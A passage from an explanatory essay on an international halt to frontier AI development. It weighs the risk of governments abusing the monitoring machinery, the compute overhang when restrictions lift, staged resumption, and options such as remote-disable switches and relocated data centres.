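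That would be a fair reply if the halt were short, but a longer halt leaves more chances for abuse. If there were a 0.5% chance each year that a government would gain control of the machinery and use it to entrench itself, the risk would be about 10% over twenty years and 39% over a century. The halt might also only postpone the danger that Scher and colleagues describe, since whoever built superintelligence afterward could gain the same power. Their reply therefore depends on people using the time to set up better institutions.

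Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, so that the powers expire unless governments renew them. Rivalry between the United States and China would also offer some protection, because each would watch for the other trying to exploit the agreement abroad. That rivalry would do little to protect citizens whose own government used the monitoring against them.

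### The jump when restrictions end

Progress that accumulates during a halt could arrive all at once afterwards, which people who study AI call an overhang. Companies would still need chips to run existing models, so the world's stock of chips would probably grow, and methods would improve at least a little. Once the limits were gone, a developer could use the additional chips and better methods in a single training run.

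Suppose that during a ten-year halt the chips available for the largest training run increased tenfold and methods improved 1.5-fold a year. The first unrestricted run could then be about 580 times as effective as the largest one possible before the halt. At recent rates, with training compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, that is about two and a third years of progress in one step. If secret or tolerated research had improved methods threefold a year throughout the halt, the step would equal almost five years of progress.

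Such a jump could undo some of the safety the halt was meant to provide. Developers would skip the intermediate models on which they might have noticed a new problem while it was still manageable. Carlsmith also worries about the effect on a society that has not adapted to the accumulated progress. But researchers would have had the same ten years to prepare, and a jump of two or three years is much less alarming if alignment has advanced by ten years in the meantime.

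Governments that ended a halt deliberately could avoid most of the jump by raising the training limit in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, with safety tests at each stage. The draft would also let the Executive Council cap chip production, which would keep the stock of chips from growing too large.

A sudden collapse is harder to plan for, because nobody would be left to enforce the stages. Scher and colleagues considered having countries destroy their AI chips and dismantle the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They rejected the idea because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

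They mention some compromises that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. The two countries could also put important data centres in other countries, which could confiscate them if either government withdrew. Any of these would make a collapse less dangerous, but each government would have to give its main rival the means to shut down a large part of its economy.
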